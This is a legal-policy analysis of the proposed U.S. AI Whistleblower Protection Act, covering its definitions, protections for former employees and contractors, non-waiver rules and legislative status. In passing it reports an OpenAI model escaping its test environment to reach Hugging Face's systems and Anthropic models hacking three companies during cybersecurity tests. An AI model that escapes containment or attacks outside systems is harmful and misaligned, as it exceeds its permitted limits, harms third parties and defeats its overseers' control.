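# Who Is Protected and What Cannot Be Signed Away: Coverage and Waiver Rules in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act

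## What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would bar employers from punishing people who report certain problems with artificial intelligence: dangers that a company fails to address, violations of federal law, and security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced system. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the bill as S. 1792 on 15 May 2025, with two Republican and three Democratic co-sponsors. On the same day, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill with the same operative wording, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) (H.R. 3460). Congress had enacted neither bill by November 2026.

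The bill is a draft anti-retaliation statute. Employers in the United States may dismiss most private-sector workers for any reason or none, unless a law or contract provides otherwise. An anti-retaliation statute limits this power by giving specified workers a legal claim if their employer retaliates against them for passing a specified kind of information to specified recipients. It does not require anyone to report, nor does it make the reported conduct illegal.

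Because an employer may still fire a whistleblower for some other reason, disputes tend to be about motive. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) give an example in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and Sayidali and colleagues think that uncertainty alone is enough to keep other staff quiet.

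### The gap in existing federal law

Congress has passed whistleblower laws for one industry or one kind of misconduct at a time, often after a scandal, rather than a single federal statute. The Enron collapse led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act. The False Claims Act protects people who try to stop fraud against the government. According to The Employment Law Group's *Win More Whistleblower Retaliation Cases* (2026), Congress had to amend that act in 2009 before it clearly covered employees who only told a supervisor about suspected fraud. A provision in the defence bill for fiscal 2013 gave similar protection to employees of federal contractors. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group that supports the AI bill, compares it with the protections that nuclear-safety and airline-safety workers already have.

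An engineer at an AI company who thinks a model is dangerous, but cannot point to a law the company is breaking, does not fit easily into any of these. The federal statute closest in subject matter is the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which protects disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even where nobody has broken a rule. However, that act covers most federal civil servants, as Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains, and does not protect a private developer's staff.

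In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. Sayidali and colleagues give a more recent example. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body, since at the time there would have been a risk but no offence.

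Existing law partly fills the gap. The contractor statute that grew out of the 2013 defence bill also covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, which may help employees of a developer that sells to the government. Some states go further than federal law, but most protect only reports of legal violations. Sayidali and colleagues single out New York's law as the exception. By their account, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects safety disclosures only where the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

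### The bill, part by part

Section 2 of the bill defines an "AI violation" as either a breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. It defines an "AI security vulnerability" as a security failure that could allow someone, including a foreign entity, to acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means.

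The second half of the first definition fills the gap by applying the civil-service standard to private employers. It is slightly narrower than supporters usually describe it. Sayidali and colleagues write of protection for employees who disclose a danger, whereas the definition refers to a *failure to respond* to one. If a researcher discovers that a model gives usable help with making a pathogen and immediately tells her manager, nobody has yet failed to respond, so an employer's lawyer could argue that her report isn't protected. She would still have an argument, since the bill protects reports of conduct that the person reasonably believes to be a violation, and a court might be reluctant to protect a second warning but not the first.

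The security definition is also narrow, covering only the acquisition of technology by a person, such as the theft of a leading model's trained parameters. A model that escapes its test environment and attacks another company has not obviously been "acquired" by anyone, so a report of that failure would probably have to qualify as a report of a danger. The technology must also be comparable to the state of the art at the time of the lapse, so poor security around an old model would not count.

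The Act describes "artificial intelligence" in five alternative ways, from systems that learn from data to software agents that pursue goals. Four of these descriptions depend on the term "artificial system", which excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors and map navigation systems. A chatbot would be hard to fit within this exclusion because the AI is the product. The fifth description covers techniques such as machine learning and does not use the term, so the exclusion may have little practical effect.

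The Act gives rights to "covered individuals," who are current or former employees or independent contractors, and imposes duties on "employers," meaning, roughly, anyone engaged in commerce who pays a covered individual for work.

Section 3(a) contains the ban. An employer may not discharge, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist or harass a covered individual, or discriminate in any other way in the terms of employment or "post-employment", because of a protected act. The ban extends to indirect measures. The act must itself be lawful, so a worker who broke into a colleague's account to collect evidence would be in a weaker position. There are three kinds of protected act, and the bill numbers them as follows:

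1. Providing information about an AI violation or AI security vulnerability to the appropriate regulatory official or the Attorney General, to a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or to any member or committee of Congress.
2. Initiating, testifying in or assisting an investigation, or a judicial or administrative action, of such an agency or the Justice Department, or an investigation of Congress, where it relates to that information.
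3. Providing the same kind of information inside the company, either to someone with supervisory authority over the worker or to another person there whom the worker reasonably believes has authority to investigate, end or otherwise address the misconduct.

For the first and third kinds, a worker needs only a reasonable belief and stays protected if it turns out to be wrong. Workers don't have to report internally first, so an engineer could go straight to a senator.

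The bill protects disclosures only to listed recipients, who do not include journalists, academics or the public. The 2024 open letter would therefore not have been a protected disclosure, although a private letter with the same content to a congressional committee could have been. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the government's frontier-model testing, describes itself as a non-regulatory agency, so it may not count as a "regulatory or law enforcement agency" under the bill. Workers who took concerns to its experts, the people best able to understand them, might not be protected.

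Under section 3(b), a worker must first file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. The bill adopts the airline-worker procedure in section 42121(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, including its burdens of proof. The worker has to show that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's action, and the employer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. This helps workers considerably when motive is disputed. If the Secretary has not reached a final decision within 180 days, and the worker has not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker may sue in a federal district court, where either side can have a jury. The bill does not expressly apply the airline burdens of proof in court. Legal 500 lists a six-year filing deadline, but that limit applies to the lawsuit, which is also barred more than three years after the worker learned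 the material facts. The airline procedure allows only 90 days to file the initial complaint with the Labor Department.

A worker who wins would get her job back with the seniority she would have had, twice the back pay owed with interest, and compensatory damages that include litigation costs, expert fees and reasonable attorneys' fees. The Secretary or the court could add any other appropriate remedy. A researcher dismissed from a $300,000-a-year job who won after two years with no other earnings would get $1.2 million in back pay before interest. The bill offers no reward for the report itself. Legal 500 notes that this differs from the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which can pay people who report securities fraud.

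The last provision, the non-waiver clause in section 3(c), would prevent any contract, policy or condition of work from waiving or altering the rights and remedies in section 3. It specifically covers agreements that would require a worker to go through arbitration or mediation before seeking relief.

### The contracts that the non-waiver clause is aimed at

Employees of AI companies usually sign several agreements when they join and may be asked to sign more when they leave. Two common terms restrict what they can say. A confidentiality agreement, also called a nondisclosure agreement or NDA, is a promise not to reveal the company's information. A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company, even if the criticism is true and reveals no secret. A former employee who tells a conference that management ignores safety may breach a non-disparagement agreement without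 disclosing anything confidential. If she hands over an internal test report without comment, she breaches the confidentiality agreement instead.

Other terms affect legal claims. Arbitration is a private procedure in which an arbitrator, rather than a judge and jury, decides a dispute. Under a pre-dispute arbitration clause, the worker agrees to arbitration before any dispute exists, typically in the first week of the job. In mediation, a neutral person helps the two sides negotiate but cannot impose a result. In a general release, usually signed at the end of the job, the worker gives up legal claims against the company, often in return for severance pay.

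AI company employees may also have equity, a share in the company's value that can be worth far more than a year's salary. Equity vests over time, meaning that employees earn it gradually by staying. Under a four-year grant that vests evenly, someone who leaves after three years has earned three quarters. Employees ordinarily expect to keep vested equity when they leave, which is why it caused such surprise in 2024 that Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, had nearly $2 million of it at stake when he refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement.

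The office of Senator Chuck Grassley, one of the bill's sponsors, argues that restrictive severance agreements and NDAs deter current and former AI staff from going to the federal government, including Congress. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), the announcement from Senator Chris Coons's office, makes the same argument. Grassley had earlier written to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the company's agreements.

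### Where the bill stands

The Senate referred S. 1792 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and the House sent H.R. 3460 to its Committee on Education and Workforce. Grassley's committee has no jurisdiction over the bill. Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center and the Center for Democracy & Technology, wrote to Bill Cassidy, chairman of the Senate health committee, to urge support for the bill.

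In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as Senate amendment 6115 to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, although S. 1792 already names independent contractors. The defence bill then stalled for reasons unrelated to AI. On 14 July a motion to begin debate failed by 50 votes to 46, after Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to the overall funding level. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the Senate had still not taken up the bill by early November, although the House had passed its own version.

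Grassley made a third attempt in late September, when he asked the Senate to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent. This procedure is fast, but according to KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026), a single senator can block a bill by objecting, and objections stopped a series of bills in the last week before the election recess. Grassley's attempt also failed, and Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November.

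The remaining option is the defence bill for fiscal 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 1 December members of Congress were still pressing to add chip export provisions to the final version, so it was unclear whether the whistleblower text would be included. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act has its own whistleblower provisions. If neither chamber's version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act passes, alone or as part of another bill, before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, both lapse, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce the proposal in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers.

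## Former employees

The bill would protect people after they leave their jobs. Section 2(6)(A) lists among covered individuals "an employee, including a former employee", and the next line does the same for former independent contractors. Section 3(a) forbids discrimination in the terms and conditions of "employment or post-employment". Someone who resigned from an AI company last year would need both provisions to complain about harm done to her since then. The definition allows her to file a complaint, and the word "post-employment" extends the ban to harm done after she left.

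Some older laws against retaliation protect an "employee" without either of the bill's extra phrases. Courts have long disagreed about whether "employee" covers someone who has left the job, which helps explain why the extra phrases matter.

### Laws that protect only an "employee"

In 1991 Shell Oil fired Charles Robinson, who then filed a charge of race discrimination with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. While the charge was pending, he applied for a job at another company, which asked Shell for a reference. Robinson claimed Shell gave him a bad one in retaliation for the charge. He sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids an employer to retaliate against "any of his employees or applicants for employment". The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that "employees" meant current employees, so Robinson had no claim.

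In *Robinson v. Shell Oil Co.* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that Title VII's ban on retaliation protects former employees. In his opinion for the Court, Justice Clarence Thomas found the word "employees" ambiguous. Title VII does not specify current or past employment, and it defines an employee as someone "employed by an employer", which could mean "is employed" or "was employed". It also allows for the reinstatement of employees, which can apply only to people who have left. Thomas resolved the ambiguity by considering the purpose of the ban on retaliation. If it protected only current staff, an employer could freely punish anyone who complained about a dismissal, and would have a reason to fire likely complainants.

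Thomas also noted that Congress has sometimes expressly defined "employee" to include former employees, though he drew no conclusion from its failure to do so in Title VII. The AI bill expressly includes them, so a court would not need his reasoning to decide whether they may complain.

That alone might not have been enough, as a dispute under the False Claims Act shows. That act forbids retaliation by discharge, demotion, suspension, threats, harassment, or any other discrimination "in the terms and conditions of employment". Debbi Potts ran a campus of CollegeAmerica in Wyoming until she resigned in July 2012, alleging that the college was deceiving its accreditor. That September it agreed to pay her $7,000, and she promised not to disparage it or to file complaints with any government or regulatory agency. She then criticised the college in an email to another former employee, and the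 college sued to get the money back. In February 2013 she complained to the accreditor. The college added a sentence to its lawsuit calling the complaint a further breach, and Potts argued that this was retaliation.

Potts lost in the Tenth Circuit's *Potts v. Center for Excellence in Higher Education, Inc.* (2018). The judges reasoned that only a current employee can be discharged, demoted, suspended or discriminated against in the terms and conditions of employment. A former employee can still be threatened or harassed, but the judges interpreted those two terms in line with the other four. A former employee could therefore sue only over something the employer did while she still worked there.

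Potts had cited a Labor Department regulation under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that defines "employee" to include someone "formerly working" for a company. The judges doubted that it helped her, because it might mean only that a former employee can still sue over something that happened before she left. If "including a former employee" stood alone in the AI bill, a company could make the same argument about that phrase.

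Three years later the Sixth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion. David Felten, a doctor at William Beaumont Hospital in Michigan, filed a fraud suit against the hospital in 2010 while he worked there. He later alleged that the hospital had ended his employment on false grounds and then, according to JD Supra, disparaged him to nearly 40 institutions. Two of the three judges followed *Robinson*. They thought that some terms and conditions of employment can outlast the job. They also worried that potential whistleblowers might keep quiet if employers could punish them freely "as long as they fire them first" (Ohio Employer Law Blog, 2021).

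The third judge, Richard Griffin, thought it absurd to call someone an employee who was not one. William Beaumont Hospital made the same argument in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The hospital added that the act uses "employee" eight times elsewhere, never in a sense that could include former staff. *Former Whistleblowers*, an article in the Michigan Journal of Law Reform, records that the Court declined to hear the case in 2022. That left the two appeals courts in conflict.

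In 2021, Senator Grassley, the AI bill's lead sponsor, proposed amending the False Claims Act to protect "any current or former employee". Orr (2021), in *Senate Judiciary Committee Advances Critical False Claims Act Amendments by Majority Vote*, reported a 15 to 7 vote for the package that contained the amendment. Grassley proposed the same change in the *False Claims Amendments Act of 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2023). Congress enacted neither. The change would have answered Judge Griffin's argument, but it would have left in place the list of punishments that the Tenth Circuit relied on. The AI bill uses nearly the same list, and its relevant additions are "blacklist" among the verbs and "or post-employment" after "employment".

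### What a former employer could still do

Blacklisting is the easiest case because section 3(a) names it. It means getting other employers to refuse to hire someone, and companies mostly do it to people who have left or are leaving. The bill does not define the term. A campaign on the scale Felten alleged would fit it well, but a single bad reference like the one Robinson alleged might not.

A single bad reference would probably have to count as discrimination "in any other manner", which must be in the terms and conditions of employment or post-employment. The bill does not explain what the terms of post-employment are. On a narrow view, they are whatever the company still owes a former employee under a contract or its own policies. A company that normally confirms only dates and job titles would break such a policy if it volunteered criticism of a whistleblower, but a company with no policy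 could argue that a remark to an outsider is not a term or condition of post-employment. On a wider view, "post-employment" covers any treatment that follows from having worked there. The wider view fits the rest of the list better, since blacklisting consists of what a company tells outsiders. On either view, the employer could still give an honest account of poor work if it would have done so had the employee not made a report.

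A letter threatening to sue is a simpler case because the bill lists threats. Even the Tenth Circuit read "in the terms and conditions of employment" to qualify only the catch-all about other discrimination, so a threat would not need to concern any particular term or condition. A lawsuit is harder to place because the list does not mention litigation, and the worker would have to argue that the suit is harassment or discrimination. In *Psy-Ed v. Klein* (2011), the highest court in Massachusetts accepted, under state law, that a baseless suit against a former employee can be retaliation, as Keating and Torrence explain in *Massachusetts High Court Expands Retaliation Protection*. If the suit has some merit, the outcome might depend on whether the contract it relies on is enforceable under the non-waiver clause.

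On facts like Potts's, a court would have to consider the claims in such a suit separately. Under the AI bill, a company could keep suing over an email to a former colleague, which is not a protected disclosure, but would risk liability if it added a claim about a report to a federal agency. Potts complained to an accreditor. An AI researcher who complained only to a private standards body would lose because the bill does not list such bodies as recipients of protected disclosures.

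Withheld benefits are the clearest example of a term of post-employment. They include severance instalments, continued health insurance, a promised consulting contract and seemingly vested equity. Employers also take a risk when they change their minds about an exit package. The law firm Epstein Becker Green draws that lesson from *Russo*, a First Circuit case about a worker who had complained of discrimination. The evidence included an executive director's unusually explicit statement that the worker was "done" because she was making unacceptable allegations.

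Former employees would also find it harder to discover retaliation. A worker knows when she loses her job, but she may never hear about a phone call in which she was given a bad reference. The 90 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department could run out before she has reason to suspect it.

### An employer that no longer pays

Section 2(8) defines an employer as a person in commerce "who pays any compensation to a covered individual" in exchange for work. A company stops paying a former employee for her work when she leaves, so its lawyers could argue that it is no longer her employer. The hospital made a similar argument against Felten when it cited dictionaries that define an employee as someone who "works" for another. *Robinson* would not help her much, because "pays," unlike "employed," can't refer to the past.

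She would have two good replies. First, the definition requires payment to "a covered individual", who need not be the one complaining. An AI company pays its current staff, who are covered individuals, so it is an employer, and section 3(a) forbids an employer from retaliating against a covered individual, including a former employee. Second, the strict reading would leave "former employee" and "post-employment" with almost no effect, and courts try to avoid readings that make a statute's words pointless.

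The first reply may make the bill too broad. If any company with paid staff counts as an employer in relation to every covered individual, a second AI company might break the law by refusing to hire a researcher because she had told Congress about the first, at least if the refusal amounts to blacklisting. Title VII expressly protects job applicants and the AI bill does not, so a court might hesitate to read the bill that broadly. The reply also fails when a start-up has collapsed and its founder, who now pays nobody, sets out to ruin a former engineer's reputation. Changing "pays" to "pays or has paid" would solve most of the problem.

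### Reporting before and after leaving

Felten reported his hospital while he still worked there, whereas Potts complained to the accreditor seven months after she resigned. An anti-fraud group that supported Felten in court urged the judges to treat this as the decisive difference between the cases, according to TAF's *The False Claims Act Also Protects Former Employee Whistleblowers from Retaliation*. That distinction would have let the Sixth Circuit rule for him without contradicting the Tenth Circuit, but it openly disagreed with the Tenth Circuit instead. The Tenth Circuit had written that the timing of the report made no difference.

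Whether an employee first reports a danger before or after leaving would make little difference to coverage under the AI bill. Section 3(a) protects "any lawful act done by the covered individual", and since a former employee is a covered individual, a report she first makes years after leaving would count. The timing does affect which harms she can complain about. A researcher who reports a danger in March, loses her job in April and gets a bad reference in June can complain about both the dismissal and the reference. If she instead resigns in March and first reports in April, she can complain only about what the company does once it knows of the report.

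People often speak up as they leave, many of them publicly. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he was leaving the AI industry and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing ahead irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, publicly backed him. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) describes an unusually broad response from lawmakers that week. The bill would not have protected either man's public statements, even though members of Congress heard them. A letter from Coxon to a Senate committee would have gone to a recipient the bill covers, but he would still have needed to describe something he reasonably believed was an AI violation or security vulnerability. A general fear about the industry's direction may not qualify.

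A former employee who writes to Congress and also posts online would have a harder time proving motive, since the company could say it was reacting to the post. But if the letter contributed at all to the company's decision, the company would have to prove that it would have acted the same way because of the post alone.

### Warning the old company

Some people would rather alert their former colleagues than go to the government. Section 3(a)(3) protects internal reports, and its first part covers reports to a person with supervisory authority over the worker. A former employee no longer has a supervisor at the company.

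The second part is more promising because it covers reports to "another individual working for the employer" whom the worker reasonably believes can deal with the problem. A head of security or general counsel would usually qualify, as would the worker's old manager if he still has the power to act. An outside director might not, since it is debatable whether directors "work for" the company.

But the second limb refers back to the employer in the first, which is "the employer of the covered individual". A former employee who has not found another job literally has no employer, and if she has joined a rival, her employer is the rival. Telling the rival about the old company's failures could then be a protected report, while telling the old company would not be. She would be protected for taking the problems to a competitor but not to the people who could fix them. A court could avoid this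 result by interpreting "employer" as the company whose conduct she is reporting. The reference to authority to "terminate the misconduct" supports this interpretation, because normally only people at the old company have that authority.

Until a court rules on whether the Act protects warnings to a former employer, a former employee would be safer writing to Congress or a regulator, because Section 3(a)(1) does not depend on any relationship between the worker and the recipient. If she sent the same warning to a regulator and her former employer, she would have firm protection for the first letter but only a good argument for protection of the second.

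### How broadly courts might read the bill

The main argument for a broad reading is the added words. By passing the bill, Congress would add "former employee", "blacklist" and "post-employment" to familiar wording that two appeals courts have interpreted differently. A court that still limited the ban to harm during employment would have to treat those additions as accidental. The bill's sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, has also described it in broad terms. In June 2025 his office quoted him as saying that it would protect disclosures by "current and former AI employees" to Congress, a federal agency or a supervisor. He did not explain who a former employee's supervisor would be.

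Employers would answer that this reading leaves them open to claims from former employees indefinitely. The Tenth Circuit worried about people who wait "years upon years" before blowing the whistle, and the hospital imagined a whistleblower who lost his job in 2021 still suing in 2046. The AI bill's time limits would not prevent this, because they run from the retaliation or from when the worker learned of it. Even the ten-year outer limit for going to court starts with the violation. If a researcher left in 2027, testified to Congress in 2040 and was blacklisted in 2041, she could still bring a claim. But the objection is weaker than it looks, because she would have a claim only if the company did something new to her, which it can avoid doing.

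Employers could also point to the bill's remedies. Reinstatement and double back pay suit a person who has lost a job, and the Tenth Circuit took a similar list as evidence that the False Claims Act was about current employees. The hospital warned that someone dismissed for poor work could report fraud afterwards, receive a bad reference and demand the old job back. The AI bill reduces that risk by tying seniority to what the worker would have had "but for the violation", since someone already dismissed would not have had the old job even without the bad reference. The bill also allows "any other appropriate remedy", a phrase the False Claims Act lacks, so a court could order a company to correct the reference.

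Courts would therefore probably read the Act to protect former employees who report to Congress or regulators, whether they report before or after leaving. Employers would have a better chance of defeating claims based on warnings to the old company, because section 3(a)(3) is written for workers who still have an employer and a supervisor there. Adding "or former employer" to that section would close the gap.

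## Independent contractors, agency workers and outside evaluators

AI developers depend on many people they do not employ. Vendors' staff label training data, freelancers try to provoke harmful answers, and outside organisations test models before release. The bill would give a freelancer paid by the developer nearly the same rights as an employee. Someone who does similar work but is paid by another firm would have rights against that firm, but probably none against the developer.

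### Employees and independent contractors

Section 2(6)(B) of the U.S. Senate bill lists "an independent contractor, including a former independent contractor" among covered individuals. Section 3(a) forbids discrimination in the terms of an independent contractor's work, and the non-waiver clause covers conditions of that work as well as conditions of employment.

The bill does not define "employee" or "independent contractor". Where a statute leaves "employee" undefined, courts normally apply the test from the U.S. Supreme Court case *Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co. v. Darden* (1992). Robert Darden sold insurance for Nationwide under contracts that enrolled him in a retirement plan, but he would lose the benefits if he sold insurance for competitors within a year of leaving and within 25 miles of his old office. After Nationwide ended the relationship, Darden began selling for competitors,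 and Nationwide refused to pay him. He sued under the federal pension law, which defines an employee as "any individual employed by an employer".

The Court unanimously found this definition circular and therefore held that "employee" had its common-law meaning. Under the common-law test, courts mainly consider whether the hiring party has the right to control the manner and means of the work. They also consider the skill involved, who supplies the tools and the workplace, how long the relationship lasts, whether the hiring party can assign extra projects, how it pays, and whether it provides benefits. No factor is decisive, and a contract that calls someone a contractor does not by itself determine their status.

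Suppose a developer hires two people to look for dangerous behaviour in a model. One works from home on her own computer, chooses her hours, invoices for each report and has other clients, so she is almost certainly a contractor. The other spends a year in the developer's office, uses its machines and takes daily instructions from a team leader, so she is probably an employee, even if her contract denies it. Under the AI bill, both could bring a claim against the developer. Under Title VII, which protects employees but not independent contractors, the first would have no claim, and the second would have to show that she was an employee before anyone considered what happened to her.

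The distinction between employees and contractors would still affect what a contractor could claim. Section 3(a) covers the terms of "post-employment" for employees and has no matching phrase for contractors. A former contractor could still complain of threats, harassment or blacklisting, because the bill lists those separately. She would have more trouble challenging a developer's withdrawal of an invitation to bid for a new project, since that is not clearly a term of the work she provided.

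The remedies also suit employees better than contractors. The bill does not define back pay for someone who never had a salary. If a developer cancels a contractor's $20,000 project with $12,000 still to earn, a court could treat the $12,000 as back pay and double it, or as ordinary compensatory damages and award it once.

### What amendment 6115 does for contractors

Sayidali and colleagues credit Senate amendment 6115 with adding independent contractors, but S. 1792 already names them. Either the amendment goes further than the bill, or their description of it is imprecise.

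The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists the amendment among more than 500 that senators submitted that day to S. 4784, the Senate's defence bill. The entry names the two sponsors and includes the usual note "ordered to lie on the table", which means they had filed the amendment but nobody had yet called it up for debate. It does not summarise the amendment's provisions.

The description is probably imprecise. Sayidali and colleagues also credit the amendment with meaningful remedies, which S. 1792 has too. Their sentence about the amendment follows a comparison with California's SB 53, so they may have meant that the federal text is stronger than state law. Five weeks earlier, all three had helped write *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), which proposes changes to S. 1792 and lists independent contractors among the people the bill already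 protects.

Early publicity may have added to the confusion, because Senator Chris Coons's office, like Grassley's, mentioned only employees in its summary of the bill. A line-by-line comparison of the two texts could still reveal a difference. The most important change would be to protect a contractor's own employees against the developer, but Sayidali and colleagues do not claim that the amendment does this.

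### Why the payer matters

A developer that uses a staffing agency pays the agency a fee, and the agency pays the worker. Since the bill treats whoever pays for the work as the employer, the agency is the worker's employer. The agency could argue that she provides her work to the developer and not to the agency, but a court would be reluctant to accept this because it would leave her with no employer.

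On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), a "misunderstanding" with one of Anthropic's testing partners had left the test environment connected to the internet. If a technician at a testing firm noticed a mistake like this before the tests began, and her concern met the bill's definition of an AI violation, her protection would depend on whom she told.

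If an employee of an outside testing firm told her own manager about a problem, section 3(a)(3) would protect her against the firm. If she told a congressional committee, section 3(a)(1) would also protect her against the firm, even though the problem concerned another company's model, because the bill does not require the misconduct to be her employer's own.

If she instead called the developer's head of security, she would probably have no protection against anyone. Section 3(a)(3) protects internal reports only within the worker's own employer, and the head of security does not work for the testing firm. The firm could therefore discipline her for taking the matter to an important client. The same applies to an agency worker who works in the developer's office and takes instructions from its staff. Her daily supervisor does not work for the agency that pays her, so a warning to him would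 not be a protected disclosure.

Her safest internal route would be to tell her manager in writing and ask him to pass the warning on. That would protect her, but not the manager if his superiors objected to his telling the client. A testing firm also has a commercial reason to withhold bad news from a client or soften it.

### Protected against whom?

The table applies the bill's wording to six cases. The third column gives the likeliest result on a plain reading.

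| Who makes the report | Who pays them | Protected against whom? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance tester | The developer | The developer | She may bill through a company of her own |
| Data labeller on a vendor's staff | The vendor | The vendor | The developer can ask the vendor to remove her |
| Evaluator at a non-profit with unpaid access to a model | The non-profit | The non-profit | The developer can end the access |
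| Unpaid research fellow at the developer | Nobody | Probably nobody | A stipend could change the answer |
| Job applicant | Nobody, or a current employer | Any current or former employer, but probably not the company she applies to | A paid trial could make her a contractor |
| The evaluating organisation itself | The developer, or nobody | Probably nobody | An organisation is not normally an "individual" |

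A freelance tester may lose protection if she works through a one-person company, as many freelancers do for tax or liability reasons. The developer then pays the company, and the company pays her, so on a literal reading her only employer is a business she owns. A court might look past the company because she does the work herself, but the bill does not clearly direct it to.

Non-profit evaluators are the most important case for AI safety. Gitau and colleagues explain that researchers at independent evaluation organisations often test unreleased models through a partnership rather than a paid contract. A researcher there might discover that a developer reported only its favourable results, misled a regulator, or released a model despite test results showing a substantial risk. The bill would protect her against her own organisation, which has the least reason to punish her because it exists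 to find such problems. But the organisation depends on the developer for access, so it may prefer that she stay quiet.

The unpaid fellow would probably not qualify as an employee. In *O'Connor v. Davis* (1997), a federal appeals court in New York held that an unpaid student intern could not sue under Title VII because someone who receives no pay or other significant benefit is not an employee. Other courts give pay less weight, but the AI bill's definition of an employer requires payment. The phrase "any compensation" is broad, so a modest stipend or free housing might be enough. If a charity pays the stipend while the fellow works at the developer, neither organization fits the definition comfortably, because the charity receives no work and the developer pays nothing.

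A graduate looking for a first job has no employer to complain about. An applicant who has worked before could complain of blacklisting by an old employer, like any other former employee. She could not complain about a company that turns her down unless it had first paid her for a trial project. The payment would probably make her a former independent contractor, so she would be protected from retaliation by that company if she reported something alarming she noticed during the trial.

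An evaluating organisation has a weak claim to protection because the bill protects "covered individuals". In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the Supreme Court held that "individual" in a law about torture victims meant only a human being, because that is the word's ordinary meaning. The AI bill's definition of an employer uses the phrase "individual or entity", which suggests that the drafters distinguished between the two. The organisation could reply that many independent contractors are companies and that the bill covers "an independent contractor" without qualification. But to accept this, a court would have to read "individual" well beyond its ordinary meaning.

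A developer could therefore punish an organisation for making a report and face little legal risk. Suppose a small testing firm tells a Senate committee that a developer hid a dangerous result. The developer ends the contract, which supplies most of the firm's income, and the firm lays off eight people. The firm has no claim because it is not an individual. Its employees could file complaints only against the firm, which would have the good defence that it laid them off because it had run out of money.

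### The proposal to cover people with access

In July 2026 the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, published the changes that Gitau and colleagues had drafted. The main change would protect anyone an employer has given access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement, so payment would no longer matter. It would cover the non-profit evaluator, as well as the unpaid fellow if she had signed the usual access terms.

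Gitau and colleagues also suggest protecting a "covered person" instead of a "covered individual", so that organisations could qualify. They cite the False Claims Act as a precedent. That act allows a "person" to sue over fraud, but its ban on retaliation protects "any employee, contractor, or agent", so it is a better precedent for covering contractors than for using the word "person".

Another change would apply the ban on retaliation to any entity that can influence a covered person's work for the developer under a written contract, whether or not it pays her. A further change would let people who do not fit the Labor Department's complaint procedure go straight to federal court.

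The proposal rests on two precedents, which support it less directly than Gitau and colleagues suggest. In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies that managed and advised the Fidelity mutual funds. The funds were public companies but, like most mutual funds, had no employees. Both said their employers had punished them for raising concerns about the funds. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids public companies and their contractors to retaliate against "an employee", which the employers argued meant only an employee of the public company. The Supreme Court rejected that reading by six votes to three. Under it, almost nobody in the mutual fund industry could have used the law.

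Gitau and colleagues call the problem in *Lawson* directly analogous to the evaluator's, since in both cases the people who see the misconduct work for someone else. But Lawson and Zang were suing the companies that employed them. The AI bill would already give an evaluator that right, because it would protect her against her own organisation whichever company she reported. She lacks the right to sue the client, and *Lawson* did not decide that a contractor's employee could do so.

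The second precedent is section 4712 of title 41 of the U.S. Code, the contractor statute that grew out of the 2013 defence bill. It protects employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients who report wrongdoing, although they do not work for the government. Gitau and colleagues conclude from it that protection should "travel" with the work rather than with the formal employer. Here too the worker's remedy is against her own employer. The statute does not let her recover damages from the government, as the client, for asking her employer to fire her.

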